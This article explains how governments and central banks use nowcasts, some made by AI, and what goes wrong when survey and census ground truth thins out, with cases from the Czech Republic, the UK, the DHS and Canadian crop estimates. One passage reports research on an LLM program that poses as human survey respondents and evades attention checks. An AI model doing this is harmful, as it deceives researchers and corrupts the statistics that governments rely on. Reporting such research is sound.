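# Risks of governments steering by AI-generated nowcasts when ground truth is scarce

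## What is a nowcast, and what does it need ground truth for?

A nowcast is an analyst's or model's estimate of a present or very recent quantity, such as this quarter's economic growth or the number of people now living in a district, made before that quantity is measured or instead of measuring it. The word comes from meteorology. Economists adopted it in the 2000s, and central banks became heavy users because they set interest rates without knowing current growth, which they learn only weeks or months later. Ministries and aid agencies make similar estimates of poverty, population, prices and disease, often with machine-learning models that use satellite images, phone records, card payments and text.

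Trust in a nowcast depends on a record of its past errors, and keeping that record requires continuing to measure the quantity it estimates. Governments run a risk when they keep relying on nowcasts after those measurements have become scarce or stopped, because the nowcasts still arrive on schedule, with the same number of decimal places, but nobody can work out how wrong they are.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
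|---|---|---|
| Nowcast | An estimate of a present or very recent quantity, before or instead of its measurement | The estimated electricity bill that a supplier sends before anyone reads the meter |
| Ground truth | The best direct measurement available: a census, a probability survey or a full register | The meter reading that later corrects the bill |
| Official statistics | Figures that a public body produces by published methods and under legal duties | The monthly inflation rate on the evening news |
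| Census | A count of every person, household or farm | The form that every household fills in once a decade |
| Probability survey | A survey that picks people at random, each with a known chance of selection | Interviewers visit 5,000 addresses that a computer picked by lot and ask who has a job |
| Register | A list that an authority updates as events happen | The civil registry's list of births and deaths |
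| Proxy signal | Something easy to observe that moves with the quantity of interest | Lit office windows, as a guide to how many people are working late |
| Label | A ground-truth value attached to one case, for a model to learn from or for a test of the model | A village's wealth score from a survey, filed beside a satellite image of the village |

Official figures come late. The Czech Republic publishes a quarter's main national accounts, including gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces), at the beginning of the third month of the following quarter (Ambriško, 2022). In late May, the latest full accounts still cover October to December. Consumer price figures take a few weeks. Poverty figures depend on long household interviews, which many low-income countries conduct years apart.

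The figures also change after publication. RTTNews' *Czech Q3 GDP Grows More Than Estimated* (2025) reports that the second estimate raised Czech year-on-year growth for the third quarter of 2025 from 2.7 to 2.8 per cent.

The delay in official statistics does the most harm in a crisis. Czech National Bank's *The Rushin economic activity index* reports that T. Adam and A. Michl used electricity consumption to produce a first estimate of the pandemic's effect on the Czech economy. They published it on 8 April 2020, before any GDP figure covering the lockdown existed.

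### How a nowcast is made

The procedure has five steps: collect signals that arrive early, fit them to past official values, predict the current value, score the prediction when the official figure arrives, and refit. A bridge equation, the simplest model of GDP, shows all five. It links quarterly growth to an indicator that comes out weekly or monthly:

growth = a + b × (change in electricity use) + error

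In an invented example, an analyst fits the equation to 40 past quarters and gets a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Electricity use this quarter is up 0.8 per cent, so the nowcast is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 per cent. Two months later the statistical office publishes a figure of 0.9 per cent, so the nowcast was 0.3 percentage points too low. The analyst adds the quarter to the record as the 41st and estimates a and b again.

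Building a nowcast is mostly a matter of choosing indicators. For the Rushin, an index of Czech economic activity, the central bank's staff tested about 200 indicators, or some 500 series including lagged versions. Czech National Bank's *The Rushin* lists the ten they kept, four weekly and six monthly, among them electricity consumption, manufacturing output and the distance that lorries drive on toll roads in the Czech Republic and Germany. Each had to make economic sense, correlate reasonably with quarterly GDP growth and move together with the other indicators. Checking the correlation already uses ground truth, and some series will pass by chance. Of 500 series with no real link to growth, about 25 would pass a conventional 5 per cent significance test. The other two requirements offer some protection against such chance correlations, but later GDP figures offer more because they played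 no part in the selection.

With many signals and only a few dozen quarters of data, a single equation gives erratic weights. A dynamic factor model avoids this by assuming that the signals share one or a few hidden common movements, called factors. NBS (2016), Slovakia's central bank, describes the calculation in three stages. First, principal component analysis approximates the factor by finding the weighted average that captures most of the signals' joint movement. Second, if the factor does not yet reach the end of the quarter, a small model extends it from its own past values. Third, an equation relates GDP growth to its own past and to the factor. More elaborate versions also handle the ragged edge, where some data series end earlier than others. For example, electricity figures may run to last week while export figures stop two months ago. These versions use the Kalman filter, an algorithm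 that revises the estimate of the factor as each new number comes in.

More signals do not guarantee a better estimate. In *Short-Term Forecasting of Slovak GDP Based on High-Frequency Data*, Lörinc (2025) built dynamic factor models on data from 2000 to 2024, with and without high-frequency series, and the version without them forecast better. Only a comparison with the official GDP series could show this.

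A satellite model of village wealth follows the same procedure with different data. Interviewers visit several hundred villages and record what kind of roof each household has and whether it owns a toilet, radio, fridge or phone. Statisticians combine the answers into one wealth score per village, which serves as the label. Researchers then train a neural network on satellite images of the same villages, adjusting its weights until its outputs come close to the labels. They test its predictions on villages they kept out of the training, then run it on every village in the country, including those that no interviewer has visited. Its predictions usually lie closer to the average than the true values do, a tendency called shrinkage.

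The scoring step differs from GDP's because it has to wait for the next survey. Testing the network on villages held back from the *same* survey shows how well it fills gaps in that year's map, but not whether a tin roof or a lit street will mean the same thing three years later.

A language-model agent, which searches the web by itself and turns what it finds into a number, departs further from the procedure. To estimate last month's unemployment in a region, it might gather news reports, job advertisements and company announcements and reason from them to a figure. Unless the user supplies a table of past official values, there is no fitting step beyond the model's original training. The agent may also do well in a test on past months because it has already read the answers. Central banks have started to experiment with language models for a related task. The Czech National Bank's *First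 use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* lists as an advantage that such models do not depend on any one economic theory, and describes the work as a first test without definitive conclusions.

### The Czech National Bank's model

The same bank runs what is probably the clearest current example of a nowcast working normally. Its governor described it in a lecture at Kyoto University, Czech National Bank's *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, which the Bank for International Settlements published on 19 November 2026. The model, a random forest, combines 1,000 simple forecasting models, each of which uses a random part of the data, and is more accurate than any one of them. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has compared the forest's forecasts with those of its own economists since 2023, using the same data and the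 same forecasting day. The economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while nobody adjusted the forest's output. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the forest's was 0.22.

The two average errors are effectively tied. A comparison that began in 2023 can cover about fifteen quarters at most, and scoring against revised figures instead of first releases could reverse the order, since the smallest revision visible in a growth figure with one decimal place is 0.1 points, ten times the gap between the averages. Neither error is negligible. *The Czech economy remains on solid ground* (ING, 2025) gives a revised figure of 0.8 per cent for quarterly growth in the third quarter of 2025, so a miss of 0.22 points would be more than a quarter of that growth.

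Models matched economists earlier than the lecture's title suggests. Rusnák's *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* (2016) tested a dynamic factor model on the years 2005 to 2012, using only the data available at each date, and its accuracy was comparable to that of the bank's own nowcasts. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. In *Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed-Frequency Data Models*, however, which covers 2005 to 2014, the bank's forecasts were more accurate than the models' at short horizons. The newer comparison is stronger in one respect, because it ran live. A researcher who tests a model on past data already knows the outcomes and can unintentionally choose a model that fits them.

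How much the economists' judgement adds is harder to measure. In a 2024 description of its forecasting tools, the Czech National Bank compared its real-time forecasts for 2010 to 2019 with simulations of its main macroeconomic model without any judgement. Errors in GDP growth one quarter ahead were 41 per cent smaller in the real-time forecasts. But "judgement" there includes feeding near-term estimates into a model designed for longer horizons, so part of the gain probably comes from fresher data, which the random forest already has. Humans still make the judgement for now, according to the lecture, but the governor expects the machine to overtake the economists soon.

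### Training, testing and warning

The Czech Statistical Office keeps this system working by publishing a GDP figure every quarter. Forecasters train the model on past figures, without which nobody could convert the Rushin's ten signals, such as those on lorries and electricity, into growth. They test the model on figures that were not used in training. New figures also show forecasters when the relation between the signals and growth has changed and the model needs refitting or replacing. The bank routinely does this for its wider macroeconomic forecasts. *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts* (Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková, 2026) describes how its staff compare past forecasts with outcomes and use the results to modify the models.

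Old data is enough to train a nowcasting model and, up to a point, to test it, but detecting that the model has started to go wrong takes fresh data. The European Central Bank (ECB) has acknowledged that most short-term forecasting models, including its own, missed the timing and depth of the recession in the 2008 financial crisis and then repeatedly overestimated the recovery. Errors in the same direction quarter after quarter are a sign that something in the economy or the data has changed. Forecasters could see this pattern because statistical agencies kept publishing official GDP figures.

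Ground truth is itself measured with error. Statisticians assemble GDP from surveys, tax records and their own estimates, and *Guiding through uncertainty*, a study of Croatian GDP, attributes later revisions partly to measurement error. Censuses miss some people, registers still list some who have died and omit some newborns, and survey respondents misremember what they spent. With a probability survey, statisticians can at least calculate the error that comes from asking a sample instead of everyone. If 30 per cent of a simple random sample of 1,000 households are poor, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, and the true share probably lies between 27 and 33 per cent.

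The gap between a nowcast and a survey includes the errors of both, so treating the whole gap as the model's error usually overstates it. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their typical sizes add up to the square of the typical gap. With a typical gap of 3 points and 1.45 points of sampling error in the survey, the model's typical error is √(3² − 1.45²), or about 2.6 points.

### Calibration, and how long it takes to check

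A useful nowcast includes a measure of its uncertainty, usually a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. NBS advises readers to judge its GDP nowcast more by the interval than by the single number. Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, argues that random forests and neural networks need calibrated uncertainty measures before anyone can use them responsibly for policy. Calibration means that a model's outputs, including its uncertainty estimates, agree with later measurements.

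Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent interval for growth every quarter. Over 20 quarters, about 16 of the official figures should fall inside their intervals. If only 11 do, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since a calibrated model with independent errors would do that badly in about one in a hundred runs. After a single year the check is close to worthless, because even a calibrated model's intervals will contain two or fewer of the four figures about 18 per cent of the time. *Jak přesně vidí náš palantír?* ("How accurately does our palantír see?"), another post on the Czech National Bank's blog, reports that more than nine in ten of the bank's short-term inflation predictions missed by less than one percentage point, so an interval of one point either side would have contained the true rate that often.

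How soon a government can run this check depends on when the ground truth becomes available. For GDP, consumer prices and registered unemployment, that takes weeks or months, and five years of quarterly figures supply the 20 comparisons in the example. A bad model can still do damage in the meantime, but the government discovers its errors while the people who built it are still in their jobs.

Ground truth is collected rarely for population totals and, in many countries, for poverty. With a census every ten years, it would take two centuries to compare nowcasts of a national total with 20 counts. Each census does let analysts check thousands of districts at once, which is a strong test of how well the model distributed people across the map. But all those districts are counted on the same date, so the census is a far weaker test of how the model behaves over time. Between censuses, officials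 depend on a modelled relationship that nobody has confirmed since the last count.

Sometimes nobody ever collects the ground truth. War keeps interviewers out of a region, or a government cancels a survey, and nobody can later count how many households were poor last March. Analysts can still test the model in other places or years, but they then have to assume that the results also apply to the missing case. A wealth model that did well in a neighbouring country may deserve some trust, but how much depends on a judgement about how alike the two countries are, and that judgement has no error rate.

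## Why is ground truth getting scarcer?

War and outright cancellation are the extreme cases. In rich countries, the more common problem is that people stop answering surveys. The statistical office still publishes a figure every month, but bases it on fewer and less typical households.

### Fewer households answer

The United States measures unemployment with the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which interviewers try to contact about 60,000 households a month. Several large American surveys had response rates of 70 to 80 per cent in the 2000s. By November 2025 the CPS rate was down to 64 per cent, the lowest in its recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) describes how a government shutdown prevented the survey the month before, but the decline began much earlier. The Bureau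 of Labor Statistics, which publishes the results, says in *CPS Response Rates* that people fail to respond mainly because they worry about privacy, interviewers cannot reach them, or they have no time.

Fewer answers make an estimate less precise. Brookings puts the 90 per cent margin of error on a US unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent at 0.3 points either side. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so with the same list of addresses, the response rate would have to fall from 64 to about 23 per cent to widen it to 0.5 points. A statistical office can restore the precision by approaching more addresses.

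Bias is harder to fix. It arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not:

bias = (share who do not answer) × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not)

Suppose a quarter of working-age adults answer a survey, and 74 per cent of them have jobs, compared with 75 per cent of those who don't answer. The survey then understates employment by three-quarters of that one-point gap, or 0.75 percentage points, and would still do so if the statistics office approached ten times as many addresses. Statisticians reduce this bias by weighting the answers. If young people answer less often, each young person who does answer counts for more. But weighting by age, sex and region cannot correct for differences between people who match on all three, such as a 30-year-old who answers the phone and a similar neighbour who misses the call because she is at work.

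So far the American evidence is fairly reassuring. Brookings reports that official studies have found little bias except in household income, which the CPS has overstated since 2020 and for which the Census Bureau has issued corrected weights. Brookings also cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response drops below 30 per cent. But the formula for nonresponse bias has no such threshold, so a survey with 60 per cent response can be badly biased if the missing 40 per cent are unusual, and one with 20 per cent response can be accurate by luck. Response in the UK is already below 30 per cent, and statisticians there have found bias that changed direction twice in five years.

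### The UK Labour Force Survey

The response rate of the Labour Force Survey (LFS), the British counterpart of the CPS, fell from 39 to 13 per cent between 2019 and 2023, according to City AM's *Labour survey failing because Brits don’t answer phones anymore, Bank official says*. The pandemic had forced the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to replace doorstep interviews with telephone calls, and many people do not answer calls from unknown numbers.

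The ONS suspended publication of figures from the survey between October 2023 and February 2024, and the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. The ONS then raised payments to respondents, added interviewers and enlarged the sample (ONS, 2026). By January to March 2026, the dataset covered 80,078 people, up from a low of about 44,000 and close to the 84,000 of late 2019.

The response rate has recovered much less, because part of the increase came from approaching more addresses. It was 25.5 per cent in the same quarter, or 29.1 per cent including imputed households, according to the ONS. Imputation means filling in missing values by rule or model. The survey interviews each household five times, 13 weeks apart, and if a household misses an interview, the ONS can carry its previous answers forward. About one in seven of the 80,078 records came from imputed households.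 If someone in one of these households has lost their job since the last completed interview, the record still counts them as employed.

While the survey was suspended, the Bank of England had to set interest rates without it. Ben Broadbent, then a deputy governor, explained in a speech that Bank staff estimated employment with a nowcasting model. It combined payroll records, several business surveys and reports from the Bank's regional agents, giving more weight to indicators that had recently forecast well. Broadbent thought the model was fairly good and the loss of the employment series not very harmful. But the staff needed an official series to judge which indicators forecast well, and from July 2023 the only one available was the ONS's experimental substitute.

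Unemployment was the bigger problem. The number of unemployed people is the active workforce minus those in work, so a good estimate of employment is not enough if the workforce is changing too. The ONS fell back on the claimant count, the number of people receiving unemployment-related benefits. But in the three quarters before the suspension, LFS unemployment had risen by a little over half a percentage point while the claimant count had not risen. The claimant count works tolerably when unemployment rises through job losses, but in those quarters employment was growing. Unemployment rose because people were coming back into the labour market and not all of them found work at once, and people who return from study or time off seldom claim benefits. Broadbent thought the survey was more likely to be right than the benefit records, partly because respondents are also asked whether they claim,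 and those answers had stayed flat as well.

In February 2024 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told a House of Lords committee that it was "pretty hard to judge" whether unemployment stood at 3.8 or 4.2 per cent. One reason, according to the transcript, the Economic Affairs Committee's *Governor of the Bank of England* (2024), is that the Bank's agents can ask firms about their employees, but people without jobs are harder to find and ask.

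The ONS has since estimated part of the survey's error by linking its respondents to payroll tax records. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) report in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* that reweighting the survey to correct for this error would raise the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, lower it at the peak of the pandemic and leave it nearly unchanged in 2025. The underlying ONS research found too few payroll employees among the respondents in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then too few again. Applying a correction based on the 2019 bias to the 2021 data would therefore have made the estimate worse. The new weights hardly change the estimates of unemployment. The ONS calls the work a proof of concept and has not revised its official figures.

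As better fieldwork brings missing employees back into the sample, the Labour Force Survey (LFS) is recording employment growth that never took place. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the LFS showed 314,000 more employees in the three months to August than a year earlier, while payroll data showed 92,000 fewer. Whether Britain appears to be having a productivity recovery also depends on which source is used. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, calculate that output per worker rose by 2.8 per cent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 on payroll data, but by 0.3 per cent on the LFS. They attribute the gap to the survey's sampling problems, although the two sources also define and cover workers differently.

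People who use the figures now doubt them too. Half of the eighteen experts who answered the CfM-NIESR survey *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* had low or very low confidence in the labour market statistics. The MP Chris Curtis made the same complaint in November 2026, when the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6 per cent while benefit claims rose. Curtis (2026) writes in *We don't know how many people are unemployed* that ministers get blame in some months and credit in others for changes that may not have happened.

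The ONS is replacing the Labour Force Survey with the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people answer mainly online. *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), from the UK's statistics regulator, the OSR, describes how the ONS is running the two surveys side by side to compare their quality. That is the right way to change a survey, but it takes a lot of resources. In May 2026 the ONS left its telephone interviewing short of staff, an error it linked to the difficulty of running two large surveys at once, and about 4,000 additional imputed records entered the data. The ONS estimates that without them the unemployment rate for March to May would have been 0.1 percentage points lower. The switch to the new survey, planned for November 2026, has slipped to 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence.

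### The Demographic and Health Surveys

Poorer countries lost much of their ground truth through a single decision. The US government launched the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) in 1984 and paid for most of the programme. Roughly every five years, interviewers visit 5,000 to 30,000 households in a country and ask about births, deaths, illness, schooling and living conditions. The programme has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. For 24 countries, the United Nations' global estimates of deaths in childbirth relied on DHS data alone.

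In February 2025 the Trump administration ended the five-year, 236.8-million-dollar contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys, along with nearly half of the multiyear awards of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that over two dozen surveys stopped. Ten countries, among them Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, had collected their data but had no finished analysis or report. Ending the contract saved about 47 million dollars a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the US aid budget.

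The programme survived in a smaller form. The Gates Foundation gave 39 million dollars over three years, or 13 million a year, a little over a quarter of what the US had been spending. Near-final datasets reached the countries concerned, and 15 surveys were under way in May 2026, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). But ICF, the company that runs the programme, has paused the five-yearly revision of the core questionnaire, and some countries have delayed their surveys for lack of money. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and Jacob Adetunji of the foundation said he didn't really know what would come of the search for a lasting solution.

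The direct loss to governments is knowledge of their own populations. According to PRB, DHS surveys supplied 57 per cent of the data on deaths of children under five in the least developed countries, and 48 per cent of the data on adult deaths, in the United Nations' 2024 population estimates. Those estimates come from statistical models, which can produce a figure for every country and year even if nobody has interviewed a household there recently.

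The survey interviews behind the conventional statistics also supply the village wealth scores used to train satellite models, which governments might use in place of those statistics. The programme publishes approximate coordinates for each village, so researchers can match its score to a satellite image. In 2020, Christopher Yeh and colleagues trained a well-known model this way, using DHS data from about 20,000 African villages in 23 countries.

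A model that maps wealth from satellite images can still work without new surveys, because the old labels still exist and ICF spent its own money to keep the archive online. But if a country's last survey was in 2019 and its 2024 round never took place, the newest labels for checking a 2026 wealth map are seven years old. Countries with the least other data are the most likely to turn to satellite maps, and the DHS was also hardest to replace in those countries.

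### Late and incomplete censuses

Other surveys depend on the census because statisticians use it to draw their samples and to scale the answers up to the whole population. The LFS, for instance, uses weights based on population estimates for 2022, projected forward. If the projection misses a wave of migration, the survey's count of people in work will be wrong no matter how many households respond.

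India last counted its population in 2011, and its next census was due in 2021. The government postponed it because of the pandemic, then repeatedly afterwards, and finally scheduled the main count for February 2027. In the meantime it has used 2011 population figures to set how many people in each state can receive subsidised grain. Nigeria held its last census in 2006 and called off the next one in 2023, shortly before enumerators were due to start. Its district population figures are now projected from the 2006 count, using birth and death rates that come largely from surveys such as the DHS.

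Even a completed census can miss many people. South Africa's statistical office checked the coverage of its 2022 census with a separate sample survey and concluded that the count had missed about 31 per cent of the population. The office adjusted the published total to include them, so close to a third of it is an estimate. It could make the adjustment and disclose its size only because it had run the survey.

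### Answers that no person gave

A survey can also maintain its response rate while AI programs replace its human respondents. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed how this could happen in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in PNAS in November 2025. He built a program around a language model that fills in online questionnaires while posing as a person of a given age, sex, education and income. The program remembers its earlier answers, imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types free-text answers letter by letter, with typos. It passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Each response cost about five cents to produce, while a human participant typically earns about 1.50 dollars, so faking responses would be profitable.

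Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have reversed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a narrow lead amounts to few people. In a poll of 1,500, a two-point lead is 30 people, so 31 extra answers for the other side overturn it. The same number of fakes would barely change an unemployment rate. The paper is strong evidence that the usual checks no longer work, but it does not measure how many fake respondents are already in real surveys. They are hard to count because successful fakes go undetected.

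Companies that let anyone sign up for paid surveys have responded to the threat with identity checks and software that looks for machine-written text. The software will probably become less effective as models improve. Organisations that choose their own participants are less exposed. The Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its American panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, so nobody can enrol a thousand invented people. Official surveys mostly work this way too. But a household that is genuinely invited and paid to take part could still have an AI agent fill in the form. Interviewers who visit in person can see who is answering, but they are expensive. The risk grows as statistical offices move online to improve their response rates, as the UK is doing with its new labour survey and as BLS and the Census Bureau plan to do with a web version of the CPS.

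### Do good models justify cutting surveys?

As response rates fall and costs rise, some people conclude that surveys are outdated and that other data should replace them. Brookings describes a presentation that portrayed business surveys as barely surviving, because so few firms respond and so much commercial data now exists. But the same presentation showed that almost all the firms had replied by the third month of contact.

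The best evidence for the argument comes from the UK. The ONS now considers payroll records the most reliable measure of the number of employees and recommends them for judging changes in employment. The records cover nearly everyone on a payroll and don't depend on people answering a survey. Where a register measures a quantity directly, accuracy alone is a poor reason to keep surveying people about it.

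Payroll records are a register, so their success is little evidence of how well models can infer jobs or poverty from indirect signals. Payroll records also leave out the self-employed and can't distinguish people who are looking for work from people who have given up. According to Brookings, Ron Jarmin, the Census Bureau's deputy director, has said that administrative data in general can supply a person's job and earnings, but that only a survey can establish whether someone without a job is looking for one. The unemployment rate can't be calculated without that information.

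A ministry that cancels the survey also ends the record of the nowcast's errors, which is the evidence for relying on the model. An old record can go out of date quickly. The bias in the LFS, for example, reversed within about a year.

Statistical agencies mostly want to use other data to support surveys. BLS says CPS estimates have stayed reliable, but warns that a continued decline would gradually make it harder to detect real changes, especially for small groups. BLS and the Census Bureau are considering using administrative records for the CPS's supplements so that respondents have fewer questions to answer. The DHS team is developing AI tools to process raw survey data and draft reports. One tool's first draft of a 16-chapter report on Lesotho was 86 per cent accurate when compared with the real report. Such tools make surveys cheaper but don't replace the interviews. The ONS's payroll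 research also needed interviews, because its analysts matched tax records to individual survey respondents.

The largest recent loss of ground truth came when the US government ended the contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) as part of a general cut to foreign aid, not because anyone had shown that satellites could replace the surveys. New Zealand's government did argue that other data could replace its traditional census, though it meant administrative records rather than machine learning. In June 2025 it announced that these records, together with smaller annual surveys, would replace the census from 2030, and it gave the census's rising cost as a main reason.

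## What happened when models replaced a farm survey, a rent survey and a census?

Canada, the United States and Papua New Guinea have all published calculated figures in place of survey or census data, and all three later measured again. Canadian statisticians wait eleven weeks to check their satellite estimate of the harvest. The United States took six months to repair a gap in its rent data, and Papua New Guinea waited three years for a census to compare with its modelled population. New Zealand cannot test its replacement for the census until the 2030s.

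### Canada: eleven weeks

Statistics Canada used to survey farmers six times a year. It asked about yields in July, September and November, and it trusted the November answers most, because most farmers have finished harvesting by then and the sample is the largest. In 2016 the agency replaced the September survey with a model to save money and send farmers fewer questionnaires. *Crop Yield Modelling Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Statistical Survey Data* (Reichert, Bédard and colleagues, 2016) calls this a first for any statistical agency. The agency also replaced the July yield survey with a model in 2020, according to its *Field Crop Reporting Series*, but kept the November survey.

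The model combines satellite images, weather records and earlier survey answers. The satellites supply a weekly greenness index, which compares the near-infrared light that healthy leaves reflect with the red light that they absorb:

greenness = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A leafy field that reflects 50 per cent of the near-infrared light and 10 per cent of the red scores 0.67. Bare soil that reflects 30 and 20 per cent scores 0.2. The weather data come from 416 stations and cover rainfall, warmth and drought stress.

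Together these sources give the statisticians about 80 possible predictors, but there are fewer than 30 past harvests to learn from. Fitting all 80 would produce erratic results, so an algorithm called LASSO selects five by pushing the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. The statisticians then train a regression on those five, using the yields that farmers reported in November as labels and limiting the influence of unusual years. Where a crop is common, they do this separately for each of up to 82 farming regions and average the results, giving more weight to regions where farmers sowed more of it.

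The size of the harvest is the yield multiplied by the area. In September 2025 the model put the canola yield at 41.2 bushels per acre, and the agency expected farmers to harvest 21.4 million acres. At 22.7 kilograms per bushel, that came to 20.0 million tonnes. Only the yield comes from the model, and the agency still gets the area by asking farmers what they have sown. Its June survey covered about 25,000 farms in 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Principal field crop areas, June 2026* (2026).

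Before dropping the September survey, the agency ran it alongside the model for one season. It published the model's yield estimates for 15 crops three weeks before the survey's, so nobody could adjust the model to match. The table shows each method's percentage error against the November result, starting with the crops where the model did best relative to the survey.

| Crop, 2015 | Model's error (%) | September survey's error (%) |
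|---|---|---|
| Canary seed | −16.8 | −21.8 |
| Corn for grain | −4.0 | −8.9 |
| Soybeans | −0.5 | −5.1 |
| Mixed grain | +0.3 | +3.2 |
| Rye | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Canola | −17.3 | −18.3 |
| Oats | −7.1 | −7.4 |
| Durum wheat | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Mustard seed | −15.4 | −13.1 |
| Winter wheat | −3.1 | +0.6 |
| Spring wheat | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| Flaxseed | −11.9 | −9.3 |
| Barley | −11.0 | −8.0 |
| Lentils | −17.3 | −10.5 |
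| Dry peas | −10.0 | −2.1 |

The model and the survey were each closer for seven crops, and they tied on durum wheat. The average error, ignoring direction, was 8.9 per cent for the model and 8.4 per cent for the survey. Farmers answering in September underestimated the canola crop slightly more than the model did. On these results, replacing the survey reduced accuracy only slightly and spared thousands of farmers a questionnaire. In the longer record, from 1987 to 2015, neither method was consistently closer either, but the model's worst errors were larger.

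The model tested in 2015 also used the yields that farmers said in July they expected, and under its rules, the agency could not publish a modelled yield for any region without that year's July answers. There has been no July survey of yields since 2020. The title of the agency's current method paper mentions crop insurance data instead of survey data, so the 2015 comparison is only indirect evidence about the model now in use.

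### Two harvests, two opposite errors in canola

The Western Producer's *StatCan stands by its model-based crop forecast* reports disbelief in the grain trade at the model's 2025 estimates, published on 17 September. Peter Watts, head of the Canadian Malting Barley Technical Centre, thought the barley estimate of 8.23 million tonnes should be about 9 million, because the model had not properly allowed for widespread rain in late July. The analyst Chuck Penner expected 3.75 million tonnes of peas, compared with the model's estimate of 3.56 million. Jay Paskaruk of AGT Foods thought lentils could reach 3.6 million tonnes, compared with the model's 2.97 million.

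John Seay, who heads the agency's crop reporting unit, defended the model. He said the satellite maps had shown greener fields in August and the model had raised its yield estimates accordingly. He also said its figures for the big crops seemed to agree with provincial reports, and that people had second-guessed the estimates long before a model produced them. He thought it unfair to compare an estimate as of 31 August with opinions from the end of September. His point about timing is a good one, but the August increase was small for canola, from 19.94 to 20.03 million tonnes according to 620 CKRM, a Saskatchewan radio station.

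The November survey, published on 4 December, found record wheat and canola crops. Wheat came to 40.0 million tonnes, 3.3 million more than the model's figure, and canola to 21.8 million, 1.8 million more. All three critics had been closer than the model. Statistics Canada's *November estimates of production of principal field crops* gives 9.73 million tonnes of barley, 3.93 million of peas and 3.36 million of lentils, so Watts and Penner had still guessed too low and Paskaruk too high. The trade as a whole did less well on wheat, with the survey result above the top of the range traders expected, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Record large Canadian wheat and canola crops* (2025).

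Most of the error was in the yields. The table compares the changes from 2024 in Statistics Canada's *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025* (2025) with those in Statistics Canada's *Production of principal field crops, November 2025* (2025).

| Crop | Change in yield, model (%) | Change in yield, survey (%) | Error in modelled production (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring wheat | +1.9 | +12.9 | −9 |
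| Canola | +6.2 | about +15 | −8 |
| Barley | +8.4 | +25.6 | −15 |
| Corn for grain | −2.0 | −3.9 | +4 |
| Soybeans | −6.9 | −11.4 | +5 |

For all five crops, the model got the direction of the change right but underestimated its size. Its estimates were too low for the prairie crops, which late rain had helped, and too high for corn and soybeans, which drought in the east had hurt. This looks like shrinkage over time, in which the model made 2025 look more like an ordinary year than it was. A model with this bias is least accurate in exceptional years, when grain buyers and officials most need accurate estimates.

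The agriculture ministry used the low figures for about two and a half months. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada (2025) based its November outlook for the country's grain supply on the September estimates, then switched to the survey in its December outlook. Canola futures, which were already falling, fell further on the day the survey came out, according to Grainews' *North American Grain/Oilseed Review* (2025), and one analyst said the crop was larger than expected. It is hard to say how much of that day's fall was due to the survey, because China was also staying out of the market.

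An analyst who started adding 8 per cent to the model's canola figure after 2025 would have made the 2026 estimate worse. In September 2026 the model estimated the canola crop at 22.1 million tonnes, almost the same as the year before and more than analysts expected (Reuters, *Canadian wheat production drops, canola output flat, StatCan says*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The survey results of 4 December 2026 put it at 20.3 million (*Alberta wheat production falls 7.3 per cent and canola harvest declines*, Calgary Dispatch, 2026). The model's estimate was 9 per cent too high, and adding 8 per cent would have made it about 18 per cent too high.

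The other 2026 errors were smaller or in the opposite direction. The model estimated that wheat production fell by 11 per cent, but the survey found a fall of 8 per cent, so the model's estimate of the crop was about 3 per cent too low. The model showed barley production nearly flat, but the survey found a rise of 8.9 per cent, so that estimate was roughly 8 per cent too low. The model again understated the year-on-year change for canola and barley, but overstated it for wheat. Part of the canola error may be due to timing, because the model's data stopped at the end of August, before two weeks of rain that slowed the western harvest.

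The November survey also has errors. The agency can revise its results for two years as it works out how much grain farmers sold and how much remains in storage, and Grainews notes that the December figures have tended to be too low. The agency has since raised its estimate of the 2025 canola crop from 21.8 to 22.2 million tonnes, which increases the model's error from 8 to 10 per cent. Seay said that the agency had no plans to replace the November survey with a model and that both government and industry wanted to keep the survey. Replacing it would also cut off the model's supply of new labels.

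### United States: six months

The American substitute was a simple rule that used no AI, so its errors are easy to follow. Economists at the Federal Reserve then used actual nowcasting models to work around the gap it left.

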